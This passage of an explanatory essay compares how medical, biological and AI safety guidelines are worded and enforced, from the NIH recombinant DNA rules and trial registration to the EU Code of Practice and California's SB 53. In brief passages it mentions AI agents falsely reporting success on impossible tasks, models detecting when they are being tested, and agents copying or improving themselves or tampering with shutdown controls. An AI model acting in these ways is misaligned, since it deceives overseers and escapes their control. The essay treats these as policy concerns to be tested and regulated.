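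The Dutch doctors also used a recommendation less if it required extra staff, resources or new skills. In *What is the significance of guidelines in the primary care setting?*, a survey of 3,098 German family doctors, respondents wanted guidelines that were easy to carry out, legally sound and in line with the fees they could charge. Many complained that guidelines fitted badly with how their practices worked.

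Guidelines seldom explain how to put their advice into practice. Gagliardi and colleagues read 20 guidelines on diabetes, high blood pressure, leg ulcers and heart failure, all rated as high quality by trained assessors. Few detailed the resources a clinic would need or explained how to monitor whether staff were following the advice. Yet *An exploration of how guideline developer capacity and guideline implementability influence implementation* explains that AGREE, a tool for grading guidelines, has criteria for describing likely obstacles, costs and audit measures. Much AI safety advice would be difficult to follow, since extra testing takes staff, computing power and time before a release. If a panel leaves out the cost, a company can more easily agree with the advice and later discover that it has no budget for it.

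### What reviews of AI guidelines found

Research on AI guidelines has focused on which principles they contain. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) brings together earlier reviews, including ones of 36, 47, 70 and 200 documents. Transparency, privacy, accountability and fairness recur. Franzke, who analysed 70 guidelines in 2022, found that they largely ignored how to apply the principles to the use of technology.

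Early AI guidelines rarely included provisions for enforcement. According to *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), only one of the documents it considered had the force of law, an American executive order that consisted mostly of instructions to government agencies. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an analysis of 21 major guidelines, judged that the available means of reinforcing them were weak. It argued that this weakness is part of their appeal to companies, which can point to their own guidelines when legislators consider a law.

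In the newest analysis, *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) examined 13 texts that the European Union, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the United Nations and the Council of Europe issued between 2018 and 2025. Only the EU's AI Act, the one regulation in the collection, contained binding rules. A legal researcher coded six of the texts by hand, and software grouped the sentences of all 13 by topic. Together, the two methods produced 157 concepts. Golpayegani and colleagues recommend that institutions move beyond high-level principles and fill gaps in who is responsible for what. Eight of the 13 texts came from EU bodies, so the collection represents Europe better than the rest of the world.

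Counting the themes in a document doesn't show how specific its demands are. A text that mentions accountability gets the same mark whether it names an auditor and a deadline or only uses the word. Reviewers have mostly relied on critics to judge specificity. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026) repeats the complaint that many guidelines are abstract and "toothless", with lofty principles and no concrete mechanism for carrying them out. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports little evidence that such documents have meaningfully changed how companies design AI, but it cites Mittelstadt's 2019 article for this, so the same verdict has been repeated for years without much new measurement. More usefully, the 2025 paper describes surveys in which AI developers understood at least some of the ethical issues in their work but felt pressure to put performance and innovation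 first.

### Testing a code on software developers

One experiment, the one Mittelstadt cites, has tested a general code on the people it addresses. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 11 dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Several of the dilemmas came from questions that developers had posted online about matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers.

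Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, for students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars cut their pollution only when it detected an official test. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code would have written software to cheat the test, and so would 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

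The experiment could have missed a modest effect because, with groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' percentages can be as large as 19 points. The biggest gap among the professionals was on a question about intellectual property, where 71 percent of those who saw the code chose one of the options, compared with 50 percent of those who did not. That gap was no longer significant after McNamara and colleagues corrected for testing 11 dilemmas. They also note that several experiments in other fields found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, though others found no effect.

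Both halves of the sample heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested whether the code added anything to a bare appeal to behave well. That is a fair test of general principles, and the code added little or nothing. The result doesn't show that every code is useless. It also doesn't show what developers do at work, because the decisions were hypothetical.

A known example seemed to influence the students more than the code did. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. People who follow the news may differ in other ways, but the result fits Shekelle's trial, in which doctors made better choices after reading worked cases.

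### Who, what, when and proof

Oxman and colleagues reproduce a checklist of details that medical guideline authors tend to leave out, which representatives of 22 guideline organisations reviewed. Under the checklist, authors should name the intended users, state precisely the recommended action and the circumstances that call for it, and suggest criteria for measuring whether care has changed. For AI recommendations, the equivalent questions are who must act, what they must do, when, and what evidence would show that they had done it.

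Three well-known recommendations differ considerably in how specific they are: the Asilomar principle on value alignment, one of the Beijing red lines and one of the Singapore principles for AI agents. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of the Beijing meeting, rules out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. The interruptibility principle in the companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* requires that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the controls.

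| Passage | Who must act | What they must do | When | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, value alignment | Designers | Make systems act in line with human values | No date | Nothing stated |
| Beijing, copying and self-improvement | Nobody in the red line itself; elsewhere, developers must show that they will not cross it | Keep systems from copying or improving themselves without approval | No date | Tests, guarantees or mathematical proofs, with no pass mark |
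| Singapore, interruptibility | Agent developers, the organisations that deploy agents, and whoever controls the system an agent runs on | Build a shutdown mechanism outside the agent's control, decide when to use it, and undo the agent's effects | Whenever the agent is running; no date for having the controls ready | No test or pass mark |

A company could claim to have met the Asilomar principle whatever its product did. The Beijing red line is much clearer about copying, and a laboratory could design a test for it. Self-improvement would be harder to test. If a manager approves a project in which a model writes code for its successor, the signatories might disagree about whether that approval covers every change the model makes. Other red lines are also imprecise, since they forbid AI systems to increase their own power "unduly" or to help weapon designers "substantially". Somebody would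 have to define a threshold for each of these words before a regulator could say that a developer had crossed a red line.

The most specific recommendation in the IDAIS statement is that AI developers and government funders invest at least a third of their AI research and development budgets in safety. An auditor with access to a company's accounts could check whether it had done this, once someone had defined safety research and chosen a year.

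The Singapore principles divide the work most carefully. To give an agent only the access its task requires (least privilege), developers limit its permissions, the organisations that use it decide which actions need fresh approval, and cloud companies supply isolated computers for it to run on. Some of the detail describes existing products, such as OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that has no network access by default and can edit files only in its own workspace.

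The contributors call the findings "exploratory" and say that the ten principles do not deal with an agent that works exactly as built but pursues the wrong goals. The Beijing statement addresses a danger much closer to that one but includes far less about how to prevent it. A panel can be precise much more easily about steps that companies have already taken than about steps they have not.

A panel could turn part of the Asilomar principle into a rule that answers all four questions:

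> From 1 January 2028, before a company sells an AI agent that can work unsupervised for more than an hour, an outside tester gives the agent 500 impossible tasks. If the agent reports success on more than five of them, the company does not release it. The company publishes the tester's results on the day of release.

These numbers are only examples, and a panel would have to argue for its own. Under them, an agent that falsely reports success on 3 percent of such tasks would pass less than one time in 300, while an agent that does so on 1 percent would pass about 62 percent of the time. Anyone could check the published results to see whether the company had complied.

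A rule requiring honesty about finished work covers only a small part of the original principle about "human values". A panel that also cared about privacy or fairness would need a separate rule for each, and some values may never be testable.

### The case for general wording

Broadly worded recommendations attract broad support. Golpayegani and colleagues report that 193 countries accepted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and that all 38 members of the OECD and eight other countries signed the OECD's principles. By contrast, 18 countries and the European Union had signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which will bind them once they ratify it, and none had ratified it by March 2026. This difference reflects legal force more than wording, since the treaty also avoids technical detail. Still, 193 governments would be unlikely to agree on something as specific as a test with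 500 tasks.

A general text that everybody has signed can be a useful start if somebody then adds the detail. The EU's expert group published general guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019, and a later assessment list was meant to put them into practice. Without that second step, other people have to settle the disagreements that general wording leaves open. For example, researchers who wanted to score companies on their 2023 promises to the White House first had to turn the promises into 30 indicators. The researchers therefore decided much of what the promises meant, even though the companies had signed them.

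General texts also tend to last longer. According to Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, the ACM code offers principles to guide decisions in varied situations and avoids "a rigid set of rules to follow unthinkingly". The 1992 version stayed in place until 2018, through the arrival of the web and the smartphone. But lasting longer matters little if a code doesn't affect decisions, and McNamara and colleagues found no effect from the 2018 version. General wording doesn't guarantee that a text will last, either. The OECD adopted its principles in 2019 and was revising them by 2023.

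A specific text can go out of date. Its writers can give it an expiry date, which the medical checklist recommends where one applies. They can also state the required result and leave the method open. The rule about 500 tasks doesn't specify how engineers should train an agent, so a new training method would not make it obsolete.

Doctors have a different reason to resist detail. Several of the studies that Gagliardi and colleagues reviewed found that doctors wanted advice they could adapt to a patient or to local conditions, and some German doctors feared that guidelines would restrict their choice of treatment. Their worry about rigid advice is reasonable, but a precise recommendation can address it better than a vague one, by listing the patients to whom it doesn't apply. Too long a list makes the advice hard to use, so the panel has to include only the exceptions that matter.

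People can also obey the letter of a specific rule while defeating its purpose. Volkswagen's cars passed a precise emissions test because their software could detect when the test was running. AI developers face a similar problem even without intending to cheat, because some models can detect when they are being tested. A rule that a person must approve every risky action is also specific and easy to document. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites warnings from Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, that users who see many approval requests begin to approve them without scrutiny.

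This is a good reason to keep the general principle alongside the specific rule. A company whose agent passed the 500-task test but deceived customers in some other way would then still be violating a principle it had signed. The rule is still needed because it makes violations easier to prove. Regulators had set a numerical limit on emissions, and investigators could show that Volkswagen's cars exceeded it on the road. If Volkswagen had promised only to respect the environment, investigators would have had much more trouble proving that it broke its promise.

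## When a funder, journal or regulator adopts the recommendation

Regulators could penalise Volkswagen because the emissions limit was law. Most consensus statements have no comparable backing. Occasionally, though, a funder, journal, regulator or other institution adopts the advice and can withhold something from those who ignore it. Biology and medicine have several well-documented cases, and Europe and California have recently tried something similar with AI safety.

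### Asilomar and the grant rules

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another (recombinant DNA). Some of them feared that an altered gut bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In response, a US National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg recommended in 1974 that scientists postpone certain experiments, that the NIH set up a committee to write guidelines, and that experts hold an international conference (summarised for Congress in Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). The NIH, which could withhold research funding, created its committee that October, four months before the conference.

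About 150 people met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where another group voted on AI principles in 2017. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH later in 1975, reconstructed the meeting from tapes and interviews in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He reports that the five organisers drafted a statement overnight before the last session. Berg, who chaired, wanted to avoid voting on each paragraph. Participants argued over the wording until the lunch bell, when Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole text. Four or five people opposed it, including the Nobel laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg. Stanley Cohen, a pioneer of recombinant DNA, protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording.

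The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA used a poor procedure by the standards of a Delphi study, with no private ratings and no settled text. Yet its statement took effect faster than almost any medical guideline. The NIH committee first met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. According to the NIH announcement (1976), the guidelines banned some experiments and sorted the rest by risk. Riskier work needed stronger physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a maximum-security one, and weakened organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines also defined the duties of researchers and their institutions, and were stricter than the Asilomar statement they replaced. The NIH sent them to about 25,000 grantees and contractors, and planned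 to ask journal editors to have authors describe the containment they used.

The guidelines applied only to recipients of NIH money. Other federal agencies soon agreed to make the researchers they funded follow them, but private companies remained exempt. Most companies chose to comply, according to Johnson. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, but neither house voted on any of them. A 1980 bill that would only have required private laboratories to notify the government of their work also failed.

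Nobody measured how laboratories behaved before and after the guidelines, so their influence can't be calculated as it can for caesareans. Fredrickson's testimony is the best substitute. In an earlier memoir, *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalled that by the spring of 1976 scientists were becoming less willing to keep to the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar. This was one reason he issued the guidelines before finishing a legally required environmental review. He ran the agency that took over from the voluntary system, so he had some interest in finding that system inadequate. But his account is plausible, since researchers who kept to the agreements risked losing a discovery to those who did not.

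The guidelines did restrict researchers, judging by the complaints. Scientists particularly resented having to get NIH approval for every change to a project.

### Rules for those the NIH could not reach

City councils filled part of the gap. In the summer of 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted all recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, doctors and neighbourhood leaders. The council then followed the board's advice and passed an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines compulsory citywide, added some requirements and banned the most dangerous class of experiment. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) quotes David Baltimore, an organiser of the 1975 meeting, complaining that the city now forbade research the NIH allowed.

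Companies reacted less predictably. Several Californian firms looked for towns with lenient rules or none. Biogen, a new biotechnology company, also considered avoiding Cambridge, but it wanted to be near the universities and found that other towns might impose rules later. It even helped to revive the Cambridge ordinance, which the council had accidentally repealed in 1978. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. But it resisted a yearly review of its permit, because the city might then shut down a plant on which the company had just spent millions of dollars.

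A rival firm, the Genetics Institute, tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to a meeting about the laboratory, and the city would not issue a permit. The company gave up on the site and eventually moved to Cambridge. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had regulations of this kind. Scheffler argues that they helped the industry grow by making its dealings with the public more predictable. The area had other attractions, especially Harvard and MIT, so the industry's growth doesn't prove that the rules helped. But Biogen's own papers show that a company may prefer a strict rule it can plan for to a lenient one that could change.

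### What historians dislike about the model

Scientists often cite Asilomar as proof that researchers can govern themselves. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, thinks this is its main legacy and a harmful one. In his view, self-regulation may get the public to go along for a while but has led to distrust. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, made a similar criticism at the time in an open letter to the conference, arguing that molecular biologists should not make such decisions without the public. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

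The organisers had also limited the agenda to hazards that technical experts could deal with. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object that this let the people developing a technology decide which of its consequences counted as problems. They report that participants at a follow-up meeting in 2000, including many of the original organisers, concluded that the 1975 model no longer suited new technologies, partly because commercial interests had grown so strong. Blue and Hogan see the same faults in the 2017 AI conference, which was also by invitation only.

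Another anniversary meeting, in 2025, drew 300 people from 25 countries and many walks of life, according to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026). The historian Luis Campos, who led its planning, told them that people remember the 1975 meeting in incompatible ways. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that some admire its sense of responsibility, others think it needlessly disrupted research, and others call it elitist.

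The critics are persuasive about who set the agenda. But Asilomar was self-regulation for only its first year or so, though both critics and admirers tend to describe it that way. Scientists proposed the rules, and then the NIH, a funder, tightened them and attached them to grants. If AI researchers copied only the meeting, they would be copying the part whose influence, by Fredrickson's account, was already fading when the NIH stepped in.

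### A condition of publication

A drug company that runs ten trials and publishes only the three that went well can make a poor drug look good. If it has to list every trial in a public registry before recruiting patients, others can ask about the seven it didn't publish. Many groups had called for such registration by the early 2000s, and American law already required it for some trials of treatments for serious conditions. But between May and July 2004, according to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*, drug companies had registered only 66 percent of the trials the law covered, while the NIH had registered 95 percent of those it funded.

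That year the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members run several of the leading journals, announced that they would no longer consider unregistered trials for publication. New trials had to register before enrolling patients from 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries in the main American registry before and after the deadline. The total rose by 73 percent in under five months, from 13,153 to 22,714. These are the figures for trials that tested a treatment, leaving out purely observational studies:

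| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies, including the NIH | 8,688 | 9,796 | Up 13% |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 | Up 129% |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 | Nearly 18 times as many |

This is much stronger evidence of influence than RAND found for any NIH consensus conference. Registrations bunched in the weeks around the editors' deadline of 13 September. Neither an existing trend nor anger over hidden safety problems with the painkiller Vioxx, which had made registration more popular, would explain that timing. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* shows that a Japanese registry peaked in the same month. Company studies of a kind the law did not cover went from 77 to 1,348, so the law can't explain the rise.

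Part of the increase came from trials already in progress, which all had to register at once. In Japan, monthly registrations soon fell below 40 and stayed there for about two and a half years. The American registry kept growing and held about 29,700 trials by mid-May 2006, according to *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies*, which works out at roughly 225 new trials a week since October. Zarin said this weekly rate was still four times what it had been before.

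Companies were less forthcoming about the details. Some named the treatment only as "investigational drug", which makes a registration of little use. Merck did something like this in 91 percent of its entries in May, but in under 1 percent by October. The registry also had a field for each trial's main outcome, so that a company couldn't measure several things and later feature whichever looked best. The field was optional, and companies left it blank in 24 percent of the trials they registered during the period. Pfizer completed it for 221 of 224 trials and Novartis for 8 of 239.

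The journals' rule also did not stop unregistered trials from being published. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites later studies that found no registration for 28 percent of trials published in ten of the most influential journals, and for 39 percent of a wider sample. Some of these journals may never have adopted the rule, while others evidently chose to publish interesting papers rather than enforce it.

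An enforcing body also needs to control something that enough people want. From April 2007, Japanese researchers had to register their trials before applying for certain health ministry grants, but monthly registrations in the Japanese registry stayed below 40 for another year. Perhaps few trials depended on those grants, or the researchers who wanted them were already registering. Almost every academic wants to publish, so the journal editors could influence researchers at universities in dozens of countries that no American law covered.

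### CONSORT, which many journals endorsed

CONSORT is a checklist of what a report of a randomised trial should contain, such as how the researchers chose the number of patients. A group of trial specialists, statisticians and editors first published it in 1996, and by 2012 more than 600 journals had endorsed it. Endorsement could mean requiring authors to submit a completed checklist, or just suggesting it in the instructions to authors or printing a sentence of support in an editorial.

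*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) brought together 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Its main comparison, based on 29 of the evaluations, was between journals that endorsed CONSORT and journals that did not. Reporting was better in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant at the review's strict threshold.

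The largest of the five concerned allocation concealment, which means keeping the doctors who recruit patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately (99 percent confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). If 30 of every 100 trials in other journals did so, about 54 of every 100 in endorsing journals would. Trials in both groups of journals were equally likely to describe the treatments themselves adequately.

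These ratios probably overstate the effect of endorsement. Editors who care about good reporting are more likely both to endorse the CONSORT checklist and to demand clear papers anyway. Reporting may also have been improving over time. Three of the five reviewers disclosed that they led the CONSORT group, so they had a reason to hope for a good result. The reviewers still said that reporting remained inadequate and that editors were not making clear to authors what endorsement required of them.

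Turner and colleagues could not find out which journals checked papers against the CONSORT list, because too few published their procedures. It is therefore unclear whether CONSORT would have achieved more with stricter editors. The comparison with registration suggests it would, but registration is easier to check. An editor can confirm a registration number in a minute, whereas checking CONSORT means reading a paper against 22 items. Dozens of journals have since required authors to submit the completed checklist, according to *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*. That moves some of the work to the authors, but someone still has to check that the form matches the paper.

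A company's public endorsement of an AI safety statement is similar to a journal's endorsement of the CONSORT reporting guideline. It may be associated with somewhat better practice, partly because careful companies are more likely to endorse. Readers need to know who inside the company checks whether its models meet the statement's recommendations, and what happens when a model doesn't.

### The European Code of Practice

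The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning dangers large enough to affect society as a whole. The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. They published three drafts and took comments from about a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce risk.

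Developers could comment, but independent experts wrote the text, as the Institute of Medicine advises when people have conflicts of interest. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys the Act. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

Several ideas from the expert statements survived. Loss of human control over AI, the fear behind the Beijing red lines, is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. They must also normally let independent outsiders test their models.

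Other proposals became weaker during drafting. The first draft listed six risks. Large-scale discrimination was later removed from the compulsory list, and AI that automates AI research, which is close to the concern about self-improvement in the Beijing statement, is no longer listed separately. The developer sets its own limit on acceptable risk. It may skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified testers and found none.

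The loss of detail is clearest on funding. The Beijing statement called for a third of AI research budgets, while the Code calls for "appropriate" staff, funds, information and computing power for the people who manage risk. The same commitment requires companies to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk and to promote a "healthy risk culture". In October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out to explain how to interpret the commitment. It offers a checklist for assigning responsibilities, where it found the greatest need for clarification. The Commission is adding, after publication, some of the detail that the drafters left out.

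Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported. The Act still applies to Meta, so its position differs from that of a private laboratory in 1976.

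For the first year, the Commission could only talk to developers about how they were complying. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models and order changes. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. An earlier issue noted that critics had complained in October about the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules, but the complaint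 fits the CONSORT experience, in which a standard became less effective when nobody had time to check compliance.

Days before the powers took effect in August, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work matched the Code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. The timing suggests that the deadline affected what OpenAI was willing to publish, but the account describes existing work and doesn't show that the work changed.

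### California's SB 53

California took a more cautious route after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to have outside auditors and a way to shut a model down. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the mathematician Jennifer Chayes. Their June 2025 report recommended more public disclosure, reporting of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and checks by outsiders. Newsom signed a new law, SB 53, that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

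California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they would do about it. At the Seoul summit in 2024, many had already promised to publish one. The law adds a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the state's Attorney General can seek if a company fails to follow its own framework or makes a false statement about its risks.

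Legislators kept the experts' recommendations on disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but dropped most of those on outside checks. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement before the final vote, so companies now only have to describe how they use outside assessors.

| Proposal | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
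|---|---|---|
| Set a level of danger that triggers action | Required, but the developer chooses the level | Required, but the developer chooses the level |
| Have outsiders test the model | Required, with exceptions | Disclosure only |
| Report serious incidents | To the AI Office | To the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days |
| Publish the safety plan | A summary, where needed to deal with the risk | The framework itself, with some deletions allowed |
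| Spend a third of AI research budgets on safety | "Appropriate" resources | Nothing |
| Who can seek or impose a penalty | European Commission | State Attorney General |

Under California's SB 53, a company that promises eight weeks of testing and does six can be penalised for breaking its framework, even though it tested for longer than a company that promised four weeks and did four. Lawyers will therefore advise companies to promise less. Publishing the frameworks counters this somewhat, because journalists and customers can compare them, but few customers will read them. Minimum standards in the law would remove the problem, but SB 53 has hardly any.

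Outsiders also can't yet judge how well incident reporting is working. The law doesn't require the emergency services office to publish its first summary until 2027, and the summary will leave out the companies' names.

### Rules that ask for what people already do

Sceptics say that enforcing bodies adopt a recommendation only once the people it binds have stopped objecting to it. If so, people credit the rule with a change that had already happened. SB 53 fits this description well. A more demanding bill failed, and SB 53 mainly requires large developers to provide documents that many of them already produced. The Code also moved towards what developers could accept during drafting.

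The older cases fit this pattern less well. When the editors began requiring registration in 2004, a third of the company trials covered by American law were missing from the registry, and universities had registered almost nothing. The NIH made its rules stricter than those the scientists had agreed on, and Cambridge made them stricter again. In each case the enforcing body lost little by being strict. A journal that turns away an unregistered trial can print another paper, but a government that drives away an AI company loses jobs and tax revenue. That difference may explain the Californian result better than any general tendency among enforcing bodies.

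A rule can also have influence by keeping an existing practice from lapsing. Suppose six companies publish safety frameworks today and two of them would have stopped next year to save money. A law that keeps all six publishing has influenced two of the six, even though uptake stays at 100 percent. The fading of the Asilomar agreements shows that such lapses do happen. But this argument is also convenient for defenders of weak laws, because nobody can observe which companies would have stopped.

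### Mistakes that become rules

The NIH made the consensus compulsory for the research it funded, but by Fredrickson's own account its guidelines needed revision within six months. The consensus was mistaken because the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines had consulted too few experts on infection, who would have known that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to start an epidemic. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, had given a warning at Asilomar when he asked one working group which of its members had experience of handling organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little.

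The mistake lasted because the guidelines had no procedure for changing them. Participants at a June 1977 workshop largely dismissed the epidemic risk, but the revised rules did not take effect until January 1979, thirty months after the originals. Under the new rules, anyone could propose a change, and the committee had to discuss it in public. Over the next thirty months the NIH relaxed the rules three times, finally exempting most work with the standard strain, which about 80 percent of studies used.

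Fredrickson warns against condemning the original caution because of the later safety record, and he is right that nobody could have known that record in 1975. The delay is harder to excuse. In 1981, Baltimore and a colleague proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but the committee eventually voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. It had found that it could correct the rules and still enforce them.

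SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that could become outdated in the same way. Lawmakers use computing power as a rough guide to danger, so if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth as much, the law won't cover them. From 2027 a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but the legislature would have to pass them. The European Code's standard of "appropriate" resources can't become outdated in this way, but it is harder to enforce.

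The NIH's mistake was also easy to notice, because researchers who could not do harmless experiments complained constantly, and their complaints eventually forced a revision. If regulators accept an AI safety test that misses a serious fault, the companies that pass will have no reason to complain, and the regulators may learn of the mistake only after an accident.

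## What followed the expert statements on AI safety

From 1976, biologists who ignored the rules on recombinant DNA could lose their NIH grants. The best-known expert statements on AI carried no such penalty when they were published, so their effect depended on politicians, funders and companies choosing to act.

Some of what the experts asked for has since happened. Campaigners tend to treat this as proof that the statements influenced policy, but it is weak evidence because a minister can do what scientists recommend for unrelated reasons.

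A mention in an official document is slightly better evidence, because it shows that somebody in government had heard of the statement. But almost every American doctor had heard of the hepatitis B recommendation, and fewer than a third followed it. Copied wording is stronger evidence, because it shows that the drafters chose to use the text. Testimony from the person who made the decision is better still, but it can be unreliable. A minister gains authority by crediting famous scientists, and Ontario's obstetricians reported changes that hospital records did not show. The strongest evidence is action that departs from the earlier trend, such as the surge in drug trial registrations around the journal editors' deadline.

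No AI statement has produced evidence as strong as that rush.

| Statement | Who should act | Request | Deadline | Strongest evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Mostly researchers and developers | Follow 23 general norms | None | Copied wording |
| Open letter on a pause, March 2023 | AI laboratories, or governments if they refused | Stop training the most powerful systems for six months | Immediately | Testimony, but only about political attention |
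| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Nobody named | Make the risk a global priority | None | Copied wording |
| IDAIS statement from Venice, 2024 | Governments and developers | Prepare for emergencies, prove that models are safe, fund research | None | Resemblance |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | Nobody | No policy request | None | Mention |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | Researchers and funders | Study the listed problems | None | Mention |
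| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | Governments | Agree on enforceable international limits | End of 2026 | Resemblance |

### The Asilomar principles in California

California's legislature gave the Asilomar principles their most formal endorsement. In August 2018 it passed a resolution supporting all 23, and a member introduced another in June 2023. The later text, State of California's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), reproduces the principles in full and counts 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other leaders among their signatories. Its two provisions are that the legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as guiding values and that a clerk sends copies of the resolution to its author.

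AGORA, a database of AI laws, dates the second resolution's enactment to 30 November 2024. That was the last day of the legislature's two-year session, when unfinished measures lapse, so the resolution may never have passed.

Neither resolution required anyone to do anything. The legislators copied every word of the principles, but when they regulated AI developers with SB 53 in 2025, they relied on advice from Governor Newsom's experts instead.

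Two of the principles address problems that governments have not yet settled. One calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to very rapid growth. In September 2026, campaigners were still asking governments to set a common limit on self-improvement. The other principle is against an arms race in autonomous weapons. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, again urged countries to start negotiating a treaty on such weapons. In 2023 he had wanted that treaty finished by 2026.

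The principles may have had more effect inside companies. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. This promise resembles the Asilomar principle that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. But the charter does not cite the principles, and OpenAI's founders were already worried about a race before the conference.

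### Two short texts from 2023

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to make them stop if they would not. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. Unlike most AI statements, the letter specified who should act, what they should do and when, but it did not include a way to measure whether a system was "more powerful".

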